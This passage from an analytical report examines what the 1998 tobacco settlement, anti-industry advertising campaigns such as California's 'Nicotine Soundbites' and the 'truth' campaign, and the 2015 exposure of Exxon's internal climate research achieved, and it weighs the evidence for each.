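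For Massachusetts alone, the economists valued the longer lives of people who would quit or never start smoking at about $65 billion through 2025. The state would receive about $4 billion and save only about $0.1 billion in Medicaid spending. Although the lawsuits had been about medical bills, the estimated savings on those bills were trivial, and nearly all the benefit went to smokers. The $65 billion figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life at $150,000, and all of these figures are projections made soon after the event by people who had worked for one side.

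Sloan and Trogdon (2004), in *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption*, modelled the decision to smoke in a nationwide sample from 1990 to 2002. They estimated that by 2002 the settlements had reduced smoking rates by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and those over 65, and by 5% among people between those ages. These are relative reductions, so a 5% reduction would lower a smoking rate of 24% to about 23%. They found that higher prices caused most of the reduction, although other measures seemed to influence younger smokers.

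Every state settled within about 16 months, so economists had no states without a settlement to compare with the rest. They had to rely on a model of what would otherwise have happened, which weakens any such estimate.

After the settlement, the companies sold fewer cigarettes but did not suffer much financially. Sloan and colleagues compared the industry's accounts for 1999 to 2002 with those for 1990 to 1998. Domestic sales fell from 452 billion cigarettes in 1998 to 408 billion in 1999 and 390 billion by 2002, but revenue rose. Profits from domestic sales were higher than expected from their earlier trend, though not significantly different from their pre-settlement average.

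Investors did better still. Someone who put $100 into tobacco shares at the start of 1999 had $162 by the end of 2002, compared with $112 in a group of similar industries and $73 in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The comparison with similar industries is fairer, because technology shares crashed in 2000 and investors often buy tobacco shares in bad times. Sloan and colleagues concluded that the settlement did the companies "no major harm". They think it helped by making future profits more certain, since the companies no longer faced dozens of state lawsuits with unknown outcomes.

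The marketing rules changed how the companies spent their money more than how much they spent. Inflation-adjusted spending on advertising and promotion rose from $7.4 billion in 1998 to $11.4 billion in 2001. The increase went into coupons and discounts, which offset some of the price rise. The large companies needed the discounts because smokers were switching to cheap brands made by smaller firms, some of which had not signed the agreement.

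### How much of the decline was the settlement?

Between 1998 and 2019, American cigarette consumption fell by more than half, and the share of high school students who smoked regularly fell from 36.4%, near its peak, to 6%. The settlement can account for only part of these declines, though the National Association of Attorneys General cites them as evidence of the agreement's "profound effect".

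Cigarette consumption per person fell by about 1.2% a year over the two decades before the settlement, though it had levelled off after 1994. At 1.2% a year, it would have dropped by about 22% over the 21 years to 2019. Combining that with the 13% drop that Gruber and colleagues forecast gives a total of about 32%. That leaves a large part of the actual decline to be explained by other causes.

In *Tobacco Control Strategies*, Rabin (2008) gives most of the credit for the fall in American smoking, from 42.4% of adults in 1965 to just under 21% in 2005, to public information about health risks, smoke-free laws and taxes. He reports that 18 states and 342 municipalities had banned smoking in restaurants by 2006. He considers litigation less successful, and doubts that exposing the industry's lies led many people to quit, since the adult smoking rate stayed fairly flat after the revelations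 of the early 1990s.

Taxes are hard to separate from the lawsuits, however. The average state cigarette tax rose by nearly 90% between 1998 and 2002. Trogdon and Sloan (2006), in *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement*, compared changes in taxes across states over time and concluded that the litigation caused some of the increase. Rabin similarly thinks the documents helped create a political climate in which legislators could raise taxes. If so, the lawsuits also reduced smoking through higher taxes, which estimates of the settlement's own effect on prices leave out.

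### Did the settlement give states a stake in smoking?

Critics often object that the states gained a financial stake in the business they had sued. When cigarette sales drop by 10%, the main payment to the states falls by 9.8%, before adjusting for inflation. If a large tobacco company went bankrupt, the states might lose billions of dollars.

The agreement also gave the states a reason to protect the big companies from competition. If the companies that signed lose more than two percentage points of market share because of the agreement, their payments can fall by 3% for each further point they lose. A state can avoid this reduction by passing and diligently enforcing a law that makes companies outside the agreement set aside money for each cigarette they sell. This was meant to stop firms from gaining an advantage by refusing to sign, but as a result state officials spend public money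 defending Philip Morris's market position.

The states' conflict of interest became public in 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might be unable to make its next settlement payment to the states, and many of their attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond.

The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer had made a broader version of this complaint about the failed 1997 deal. They calculated that the proposed payments would have cost the companies about $1 billion a year and brought the government about $13 billion, with smokers paying the difference. In their view, "only consumers, in whose name many of the lawsuits were filed, lost out."

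Although the 1998 settlement tied the states' payments to cigarette sales, the states did not act as though they wanted people to keep smoking. They raised cigarette taxes sharply in the years that followed, which reduced sales and therefore the payments they received. They also had a financial interest in smoking long before the settlement, because they already taxed cigarettes. People who quit because of the higher price gained years of life, a benefit that a calculation of who pays the tax leaves out. Smokers who did not quit became poorer, and many were already poor.

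The objection applies more strongly to how the states spent the money. In fiscal year 2026 they planned to spend $728.6 million on preventing smoking and helping people quit, which was 3.4% of the $21.7 billion they expected from settlement payments and tobacco taxes, and only 22% of what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*, Maine was the only state to meet the recommended level, and the industry spent almost twelve times as much on marketing as the states planned to spend on these programs.

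The agreement allows legislators to spend the money on things unrelated to tobacco or health, though it forbids the companies to lobby for such spending. Attorneys general can settle a lawsuit, but in most states only the legislature can decide how to spend public money. A speaker quoted in the American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement* said that going much further might have meant seeking legislators' approval for the settlement itself.

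### A judgment without a bill

The federal government tried to take the industry's profits, which the states had not done. It asked Judge Kessler to make the companies surrender $280 billion they had earned through fraud. In February 2005, during the trial, an appeals court ruled that she could not. The civil part of the racketeering law allows judges to "prevent and restrain" future violations, and the court held that taking away past profits does neither. Because Kessler had already dismissed the claims for medical costs, her 2006 judgment contained thousands of findings against the companies but no damages.

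Instead, she ordered them to stop making false statements about smoking, stop describing cigarettes as "light" or "low tar", and publish corrections. The corrections had to address the companies' false statements about health, addiction and nicotine, but not their denials that they marketed to young people.

The companies fought over the wording of the corrections for years. The first ones appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, eleven years after the judgment, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*. Signs went up in shops in 2023. By then most people already knew that smoking was deadly. Surveys can measure how many people saw the statements, but it is much harder to show that the statements made anyone quit, partly because the companies had meanwhile raised prices, paid for earlier anti-smoking advertisements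 and faced higher taxes. The corrections have some value as a public admission, but they came too late to be a good test of whether such statements reduce smoking.

Congress did more in 2009, when it passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. The FDA had claimed this authority in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. The new law banned fruit and candy flavours in cigarettes, though not menthol, and required companies to get the agency's permission before selling new products or claiming that a product was less harmful. It did not allow the FDA to ban cigarettes altogether. Philip Morris supported the bill, while several of its competitors opposed it.

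Engstrom and Rabin argue that lawsuits can help bring about regulation. The 2009 law loosely fits that pattern, since the documents had destroyed much of the industry's political support. But it passed more than a decade after the state settlements, and a new Congress and president were also a major reason it passed.

The First Amendment limits how far the government can restrict advertising, and tobacco companies regularly challenge such restrictions in court. They have a much harder time challenging the restrictions they agreed to in the 1998 settlement. State attorneys general can therefore still enforce the settlement's billboard ban and other marketing terms, even where the FDA might lose in court if it imposed the same restrictions.

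## Did advertisements that attacked tobacco executives reduce smoking?

Advertisements that attacked the tobacco industry probably persuaded some teenagers not to smoke. It is unknown whether attacking individual executives helped, because few advertisements did so and researchers mostly measured the effects of whole campaigns. The best-known advertisement to feature real executives ran in California in 1994, and the state soon withdrew it.

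### "Nicotine Soundbites"

In 1988 Californians voted to raise the state cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and to spend a fifth of the money on reducing smoking. The state health department hired a Los Angeles advertising agency, whose first advertisement, in April 1990, attacked the tobacco industry. An actor playing a tobacco executive told the people in a smoky boardroom that the business needed 3,000 "fresh new volunteers" every day to replace the smokers who had quit or died. The executive was fictional, and the script named no company. Lawyers for the Tobacco Institute considered a defamation suit but advised that it had no realistic chance of succeeding, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions*.

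In 1994 the state used real executives in an advertisement called "Nicotine Soundbites." It showed four of the chief executives who had testified to Congress that April taking the oath and then denying that nicotine was addictive. An announcer said the industry was now trying to tell people that secondhand smoke wasn't dangerous, and the words "Do they think we're stupid?" appeared on the screen.

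One of the four was James Johnston, the chairman of R.J. Reynolds. On 6 October his lawyers wrote to Kim Belshé, the director of the health department, threatening to sue for libel. They said the producers had made it look as though Johnston had committed perjury by repeating the words "under oath" behind his testimony on the soundtrack. *R.J. Reynolds letter prompts stations to pull controversial ad* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1994) reports that the lawyers also cited an article in which an advertising executive said the echo was meant to emphasize that the men were lying. Johnston could also say that his own testimony had relied on a definition of addiction.

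Belshé called the echo "an artistic device" and said the issue was the industry's credibility, not any individual's truthfulness. This defence was awkward because the advertisement consisted largely of individuals testifying.

Johnston's lawyers sent similar letters to all 22 television stations carrying the advertisement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some TV Stations Drop Anti-Smoking Ad*. A Reynolds spokeswoman put the number at nine and denied that the company had threatened anyone. Three stations, in Los Angeles, Oakland and San Francisco, stopped airing it. The National Cancer Institute reports that stations that had refused to run the advertisement later relented, but Governor Pete Wilson's administration then withdrew it.

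State officials did not announce that decision. The Los Angeles Times later learned of it from internal documents, and Belshé acknowledged that Reynolds's threats had influenced her, according to California Healthline, a digest of health news. Wilson said the state could send a strong message without defaming people. In 1996 his administration also barred the campaign from using the terms "tobacco industry", "profit", "nicotine addiction" and "lies".

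Wilson's successor, Gray Davis, brought "Nicotine Soundbites" back in May 1999, saying he saw no legal problem with it. California Healthline's *Tobacco* reported that Philip Morris complained that the new series of advertisements misrepresented the company, but that its spokeswoman did not know whether it would sue. Johnston's threat had kept the advertisement off television for years, though no court had ruled it libellous.

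### The anti-vilification clause

When tobacco companies settled with the states, they tried to prevent more advertisements like California's. In their 1997 settlement with Florida, they agreed to pay $200 million for a two-year programme to reduce smoking among people under 18, provided that the state did not use the money against them or their brands. The teenagers who helped design Florida's advertisements called the campaign "truth". Its slogan was "Their brand is lies. Our brand is Truth", and it deliberately did not specify who "they" were. The restriction ended in September 1998 because Texas had settled without one and Florida was entitled to terms at least as good.

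The companies obtained a similar restriction in the Master Settlement Agreement two months later. They agreed to pay $1.45 billion over five years for a national education fund to be run by a new organization, the American Legacy Foundation. An anti-vilification clause bars the foundation from spending the fund on a "personal attack on, or vilification of," a person, company or government agency. The clause applies even if an advertisement identifies a person only by their employer.

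The companies were therefore willing to pay for advertisements saying that cigarettes are addictive and deadly, but not for advertisements about their own conduct. This suggests that they feared attacks on their conduct more than health warnings, but it doesn't show that such attacks reduce smoking more. The companies were facing hundreds of lawsuits and had good reason to worry about what future jurors thought of them, and executives may have disliked paying for insults to themselves.

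### Lorillard's lawsuit

The foundation expanded the "truth" campaign nationwide in 2000. In one advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent the number of people tobacco killed each day. The foundation was trying to reach rebellious teenagers, who were the most likely to start smoking and the least likely to listen to adults who told them not to.

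In January 2002 Lorillard told the foundation it intended to sue over the campaign. The foundation sued first, in Delaware, and asked the court to declare that its advertisements complied with the agreement. Lorillard initially asked for $1 in damages, but later demanded the return of everything it had paid the foundation since 1999. If Lorillard had won, the other companies could have made the same demand, and the foundation might not have survived.

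Lorillard based its case on four advertisements.

| Advertisement | What happens | Who is identified |
|---|---|---|
| "Shredder" | Two youths park a wood chipper outside a tobacco company and offer to destroy its embarrassing reports. | Nobody. The building is Philip Morris's headquarters, but the advertisement does not say so. |
| "Hypnosis" | Youths drive past large houses playing a recording that urges tobacco executives to look for new jobs. | Nobody |
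| "Lie Detector" | Youths try to deliver a lie detector to a tobacco company's vice president of marketing. | An employee, apparently by her first name, Rita |
| "Dog Walker" (radio) | A man telephones Lorillard and offers to sell it dog urine, which contains urea, a chemical also found in cigarettes. | Lorillard, and an employee who answers the phone with his full name |

The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006 but agreed with Lorillard on one point. The trial judge had thought phrases such as "Big Tobacco" were too general to break the agreement. The higher court disagreed because the clause protects people and companies "individually or collectively", so the foundation couldn't avoid it just by leaving out names.

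The foundation won because of what "vilification" and "personal attack" mean. The agreement defined neither term, so the court used the dictionaries Lorillard had cited and concluded that vilification is a denunciation that is "both unfounded and abusive or slanderous". Lorillard had not disputed the facts in the advertisements. It accepted that the reports in "Shredder" existed, that a tobacco company had contradicted itself about whether nicotine was addictive, and that cigarettes contained urea.

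The court described a personal attack as a verbal assault made in an offensive, belligerent and fiercely critical manner. It found no such attack in the advertisements because the youths in them were usually friendly and offering to help. This interpretation took their sarcasm very literally. The ruling also left the foundation with less freedom than its victory might suggest. A personal attack, as the court described it, does not have to be false, so an accurate but furious advertisement about a named chief executive might still have broken the agreement.

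The foundation lost on one point at trial. Its website had let visitors send tobacco company employees a form letter with blanks to fill in, and some of the messages that reached Lorillard were abusive. The trial judge found that these emails were personal attacks on individuals but ordered no remedy, because Lorillard had blocked the messages for less than $1,000 and the foundation had already removed the feature.

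While that case was going on, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard sued California over its advertisements in April 2003. They argued that the state was violating the First Amendment by making them pay for speech against themselves, and that the campaign damaged their reputations and their right to a fair trial. In Kaye's television report on the case, *Smoke and Fire*, Reynolds lawyer Joe Escher said no other litigant had faced a $200 million government campaign intended to make it lose lawsuits. He also complained about the advertisements' fictional executives. One advertisement showed them planning an anti-smoking campaign that was really meant to get children to smoke, and Escher said nobody had any evidence that this had happened. State officials replied that they could support every claim with research or the industry's own documents.

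A federal judge dismissed the suit in July 2003, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in September 2004. It held that using a lawful tax to pay for lawful government advertisements does not violate the First Amendment. The companies lost both cases, but Ibrahim and Glantz point out in *Tobacco industry litigation strategies to oppose tobacco control media campaigns* that defending against the suits cost the campaigns money and slowed their work.

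### Did teenagers smoke less?

Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005) produced the most influential estimate of the national campaign's effect in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*. They used an annual survey of about 50,000 students aged roughly 13 to 18, from 1997 to 2002. The foundation advertised on cable channels, and many more households had cable in some parts of the country than in others, so some teenagers saw far more of the campaign. If the advertisements worked, smoking should have fallen fastest where teenagers saw the most of them.

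The researchers measured exposure in gross rating points, which are the percentage of the target audience a campaign reaches multiplied by the number of times it reaches them. A score of 1,000 could mean that half of all teenagers saw the advertisements 20 times each. The researchers compared the country's 210 television markets, adjusting for differences such as family income, parents' education, cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control.

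Smoking was lower where exposure to the campaign was higher. Between 1999 and 2002 the share of students who smoked fell 7.3 percentage points, from 25.3% to 18.0%. In the researchers' model, it would have fallen only to 19.6% without the campaign, so the campaign accounted for 1.6 of the 7.3 points, or about 22% of the decline. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates social programmes, puts the effect at roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

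This is a good study for a campaign that ran everywhere at once. But places with a lot of cable television differ from places without it, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure. In *Media Campaigns and Tobacco Control*, Slater also raises a concern about the evaluators' close relationship with the campaign.

Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009), in *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation*, reached a similar conclusion with different data. They followed a national sample of 8,904 people aged 12 to 17 in 1997 and estimated that the campaign had stopped about 450,000 young people from trying smoking by 2004.

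Researchers also tested the foundation's "truth" campaign by randomly assigning matched communities to receive extra advertising or no extra advertising, and surveyed about 35,000 students in seven communities. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, report that the communities did not differ significantly afterwards in smoking or in attitudes towards it. The extra advertising barely increased the number of students who had noticed the campaign, so this result isn't strong evidence that the advertisements failed.

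Davis and colleagues therefore compared individual students. Those who remembered frequently seeing "truth" advertisements were less likely to start smoking. But teenagers who already disliked smoking may have paid more attention to the advertisements, and fewer than half of the students completed all three surveys. A comparison with Philip Morris's campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", makes the result somewhat more believable. Students who remembered that campaign were more likely to say they would smoke soon. If students remembered anti-smoking advertisements only because they already disliked cigarettes, the results for the two campaigns should have been similar.

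Any effect may also have been temporary. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* used data from 2002 to 2017 and found no evidence that people exposed to the advertisements in their last year of school were less likely to have started smoking by age 19 or 20.

Florida's earlier campaign provides weaker evidence, though its results look more dramatic. In its first year, smoking fell from 18.5% to 15.0% among middle school students (a relative decline of about 19%) and from 27.4% to 25.2% among high school students (about 8%). Tobacco companies raised prices in November 1998, which would be expected to cut sales by about 8%. The price rise could explain much of the decline among high school students, but probably not all of the decline among middle school students, unless younger students are much more sensitive to price.

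Florida's legislature and its new governor, Jeb Bush, cut the programme's budget from $70.5 million to $38.7 million in 1999, and the campaign later ended. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media Campaign* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) reports that smoking continued to fall at first, but had risen significantly among 16- and 17-year-olds by 2006. A delayed rise is consistent with new teenagers growing up without the advertisements, but many other things changed in those years.

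In California, adult smoking fell from 22.7% to 18% between 1989 and 1993, about twice as fast as in the country as a whole. The decline slowed after the Wilson administration weakened the campaign. The administration softened the attacks on the industry, but it also cut the number of advertisements produced from 113 in 1990 to about 20 a year by the mid-1990s. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether the softer message or the smaller campaign slowed the decline.

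### Executives, companies or disease?

Campaigners had reason to think that attacks on the industry worked better than health warnings. In 1998 Lisa Goldman and Stanton Glantz, the professor who had received the leaked Brown & Williamson papers, reviewed eight kinds of anti-smoking message, relying largely on focus groups. They concluded that messages about the industry's manipulation and about secondhand smoke were the most effective. The Delaware court cited their article to explain why the foundation had chosen its approach. But focus groups show what people say about an advertisement, which may not reliably predict whether they later smoke.

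In a more rigorous test, Pechmann and Reibling (2006, *Antismoking advertisements for youths*) randomly assigned 1,725 students at eight California schools, most of them about 14 or 15, to watch one of nine videotapes. Each tape had the same kind of television programme with a different set of advertisements. Advertisements showing young people with serious diseases caused by tobacco reduced students' stated intention to smoke, except among students with conduct disorder. Advertisements attacking the industry did not significantly reduce it.

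Students reported their intentions just after watching a videotape, and they may decide differently at a party six months later. California teenagers had also been watching attacks on the industry for years and may have grown tired of them. Slater adds that an experiment like this can test only particular advertisements, so a well-made example of one approach may beat a poor example of another.

Other research suggests that the way an advertisement is made matters a great deal. In *The Effect of Antismoking Advertisement Executional Characteristics on Youth* (Terry McElrath, 2005), 268 young people rated 50 anti-smoking advertisements. Personal testimony and disturbing images had the strongest effect on how well they remembered the advertisements and how much they engaged with them.

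Attacks on the industry are difficult to separate from health messages, even in principle. Pechmann and Reibling found that the advertisements about young victims also turned viewers against the industry. The body bags outside a company's headquarters were both a health message and an accusation. Part of the success of "truth" may have come from telling teenagers how many people smoking kills.

In 2012, Ruth Malone, Quinn Grundy and Lisa Bero reviewed 60 studies of industry denormalisation. Most suggested that it reduced smoking and discouraged people from starting, though results for some other outcomes were mixed. This evidence is substantial, but the largest campaigns combined several kinds of message, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of attacking the industry. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence*, another 2012 review, concluded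 that it was not clear which messages worked best. It cited research suggesting that young people respond more to messages about the industry's deception, and adults to graphic depictions of disease.

Another advantage of attacking the industry may be that it avoids stigmatizing smokers. Researchers also use "denormalisation" for measures that make smoking itself less acceptable, such as indoor smoking bans. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites* notes that these measures can stigmatize people who are unable to quit. Paul Keye, who produced California's first advertisement, told Kaye that blaming the industry put parents and children, and smokers and nonsmokers, on the same side.

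None of these studies tested whether naming an executive helps. The "truth" campaign, which produced the best data, hid the faces of the tobacco employees it filmed, and the few real people it identified were not chief executives. "Nicotine Soundbites" was one advertisement in a large campaign, so its effect can't be isolated from California's smoking figures. Researchers could have run a fairly simple experiment, showing some teenagers Johnston's testimony and others the same denial in a written statement from R.J. Reynolds, then following both groups to see who started smoking.

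The drawbacks of using real people are better documented than the benefits. Lawyers thought the industry had little chance of winning a libel case over a fictional executive, but a threat from one real executive led three stations and eventually the state to drop an advertisement. Using real executives might still have been worthwhile if viewers found an executive's face more persuasive than a company's name, which is plausible but untested.

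The evaluations measured whether the public smoked less, so they also don't show whether executives behaved better. The companies' best-documented response was to resist the campaign. In May 1990, a month after California's first advertisement appeared, a Philip Morris official wrote that the state's budget crisis offered an excellent chance to divert the campaign's money to other programmes. The official added that "under no circumstances can we visibly participate in this process."

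## What did oil executives know about climate change, and what did exposing it achieve?

Senior managers at Exxon heard in 1977 that burning fossil fuels would probably warm the planet. By the end of the 1980s the company was trying to persuade the public that the science was too uncertain to justify cutting emissions. Journalists connected these two facts in 2015, and lawyers and legislators have relied on their evidence since. The exposure did less to change Exxon, which had largely stopped denying climate change before the journalists published. There is little sign that the company lobbies differently because of their reporting.

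### Exxon's research

In July 1977 James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, briefed the company's management committee, which included its chairman, president and senior vice presidents. He told them scientists generally agreed that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was the most likely way people were influencing the climate. A year later he told a wider group of managers that outside researchers expected a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air to warm the planet by 2 to 3°C. He also said that "hard decisions" about energy might become critical within five to ten years. Reporters at Inside Climate News, a nonprofit news organization, found his written summaries and described them in the series collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

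Exxon responded by paying for research. It budgeted more than $1 million over three years to equip a supertanker with instruments to measure how quickly the oceans absorb carbon dioxide, and in 1980 it assembled a team of climate modellers. In 1982 its environmental affairs office wrote a primer for managers and told them not to distribute it outside the company. The office wrote that preventing warming "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion" and that the sea could rise by about five metres if the Antarctic ice sheet melted.

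The primer also said that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming, and that it would be premature to change energy use significantly. Cigarettes were already killing people when the tobacco presidents met in 1953, but Exxon's managers in 1982 had a forecast. Their scientists expected the serious harm to come decades later, so managers could honestly disagree about how soon to act.

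Exxon also let its scientists publish. In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who ran theoretical research at one of its laboratories, reported that Exxon's models agreed with the scientific consensus. He warned that publishing the results might draw attention to the company's main business, but said Exxon had an "ethical responsibility" to allow it. Exxon's researchers published at least three papers over the next two years.

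By then the company was cutting the programme. A 1981 planning study had advised against expanding it, partly because there was "no near term threat of legislation to control CO2". In June 1982 a manager reduced that year's budget from $900,000 to $385,000, and the next year's to $150,000.

Other oil companies were following the science too. From 1979 to 1983 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, ran a task force in which scientists from Exxon, Mobil, Texaco, Shell and others shared climate research.

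### Lee Raymond's speeches

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that global warming had begun. The United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) the same year to assess the evidence. An Exxon employee proposed in an internal memo that year that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Exxon then helped found the Global Climate Coalition, an alliance of large companies that lobbied against limits on emissions.

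Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive from 1993 to 2005, publicly questioned the evidence for human-caused climate change. In 1996 he told an audience in Detroit that the evidence was "inconclusive" on whether human activities were significantly affecting the climate. In October 1997, two months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions, he told an oil industry congress in Beijing that "the earth is cooler today than it was 20 years ago". Climate agencies declared 1997 the warmest year yet measured. In a 2005 television interview he was still citing sunspots and the wobble of the Earth as influences on the climate.

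Memos from the early 1980s don't prove that Raymond was lying. He may have distrusted the models, and several scientists from Exxon's early programme, including Cohen, later took his side. But the evidence had grown stronger by the time he spoke. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) points out that in 1995 the IPCC found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, in a chapter that an Exxon scientist contributed to. That year the Global Climate Coalition's own science primer, which Mobil helped write, rejected the contrarian theories then circulating.

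Raymond was therefore contradicting experts on his own side, which looks at least reckless. Recklessness was enough to prove intent in the federal tobacco case, but no court has ruled on Raymond's speeches. His claim about a cooler earth was wrong, and anyone could have checked it against published temperature records.

### Comparing the papers with the advertisements

Harvard researchers Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared ExxonMobil's "advertorials", paid columns on the opinion page of *The New York Times*, with its scientific and internal papers. They collected 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company formed when the two merged in 1999, and recorded whether each one acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and that people were causing it.

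| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Of those, acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertisements | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Only three of the 26 advertisements that took a position plainly acknowledged human-caused warming, while 21 (81%) expressed doubt. One researcher coded every document, and both independently coded a random sample of 36 documents as a check. They agreed on the overall position of 89% of those.

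The 80% figure for internal documents depends on a generous rule. Supran and Oreskes did not count doubts that warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubts that people were causing it in documents from 1995 or earlier, because the IPCC had not yet settled those questions. Without this rule, only 17% of the internal documents that took a position plainly acknowledged human-caused warming, and 61% mixed acknowledgement with doubt. The rule is reasonable, since scientists in 1982 were right to be unsure. But nearly all the internal documents date from before the 1990 IPCC report, while the advertisements ran from 1989 to 2004, so the headline comparison partly compares different periods. It is fairer to compare the advertisements with papers that the company's scientists published in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which contradicted advertisements from the same years.

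ExxonMobil had complained since 2015 that its critics relied on "deliberately cherry-picked statements", and it posted internal documents online so people could judge for themselves. Supran and Oreskes included those documents in their study. In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a more specific reply. His two main objections, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, were that the researchers had examined only a small share of the advertisements, which the campaign group Greenpeace had selected, and that they had used Mobil's advertisements to contradict Exxon's research.

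The first objection is weak. Supran and Oreskes answered in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) that at most 4% of the companies' advertorials took any position on global warming. They then analysed 1,448 advertisements and reached the same conclusion.

The second objection is stronger. Before 1999 Exxon and Mobil were competitors, and one company's memo can't show that the other was lying. Supran and Oreskes replied with a 1983 Mobil report that said warming could flood coastal cities and lead governments to restrict fossil fuels. They also had later evidence that didn't depend on combining the two firms. In 2000 the merged company ran an advertisement titled "Unsettled Science", and the scientist whose data it used called it "very misleading".

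Swarup also cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor, without disclosing that ExxonMobil had paid her to write it. Supran and Oreskes have interests of their own. A Rockefeller charity helped fund their 2017 study, and both have supported campaigns urging investors to sell fossil fuel shares and have given expert help in some of the lawsuits against oil companies. But they published the quotations behind their judgement of every document, so sceptics can check their work.

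### How good were Exxon's forecasts?

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the company's forecasts with what happened. They found 16 temperature projections in 12 documents that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists wrote between 1977 and 2003. The scientists modelled 12 of these themselves, mostly with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

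The researchers compared the warming in each projection with observed temperatures up to 2019. A projection passed if the difference between the two was within the margin of error. They counted the results in several ways:

- Ten of the 16 projections (63%) matched the observed rate of warming.
- Twelve of the 16 (75%) matched after the researchers allowed for the difference between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels.
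- Ten of 12 (83%) matched the observed rate when the researchers counted each graph or table once, even if it contained several scenarios.

On average, the company's scientists predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same. The company's projections averaged 67%, which means their typical error was about a third as large as the error from that assumption. The academic and government projections averaged 69%.

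The uncertainty the scientists reported at the time is better evidence of what managers knew than the accuracy of these forecasts, which nobody could have known in 1982. That uncertainty was about as large as in academic forecasts, and too small to include the possibility that fossil fuels would cause no warming. Rex Tillerson, Raymond's successor, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough to tell how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C.

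### Most of the science was public

Exxon's scientists were about as good at forecasting as academics, who published their work. Presidential science advisers reported in 1965 that fossil fuels might change the climate by 2000. The National Academy of Sciences published a survey of the problem in 1977, the year of Black's briefing. Five of the 12 documents with Exxon forecasts were peer-reviewed papers.

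Judge Kessler found that cigarette companies had suppressed research, including research on how they controlled nicotine, whereas Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil did not suppress climate science and even contributed to it. They accuse the company of contributing "quietly to the science and loudly to raising doubts about it". Half of its peer-reviewed papers had been cited no more than 21 times, while each of its advertisements in the *Times* cost about $31,000 in 2016 dollars and could reach millions of readers.

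Because the science was public, reliance is harder to prove. A senator who heard Raymond in 1997 could also read the IPCC's reports. That July the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and senators could hold that position without doubting the science. But a State Department briefing paper from June 2001 recorded an official thanking the Global Climate Coalition because President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol "in part, based on input from you". The industry evidently had influence, but its money and access may have mattered more than whether anyone believed its account of the science.

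The companies' lawyers can also use the public record to argue, as the cigarette makers' lawyers did, that customers and governments knew about the danger. This argument doesn't excuse a false advertisement, but it makes it harder to show that the advertisement caused a particular harm.

### The 2015 investigations and the subpoenas

Much of Exxon's campaign against climate science was public before 2015. *The New York Times* had reported on a 1998 plan that an Exxon lobbyist helped develop. The plan defined victory as the point when average citizens recognized "uncertainties in climate science". In 2006 the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, complained to Exxon that the company was funding groups that misrepresented the evidence.

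On 16 September 2015, after an eight-month investigation, Inside Climate News began publishing the missing proof of how much Exxon's managers had known. Within weeks, a team from the Columbia Journalism School and the *Los Angeles Times* had independently reported similar findings. Campaigners adopted the slogan #ExxonKnew, which was a shrewd choice because the documents prove Exxon's knowledge better than any other part of the case.

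New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, subpoenaed ExxonMobil for more documents in 2015, and the attorneys general of Massachusetts and the US Virgin Islands opened their own investigations. In 2016, attorneys general from 17 states and territories said they were considering working together on climate cases. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, also began examining what ExxonMobil told investors.

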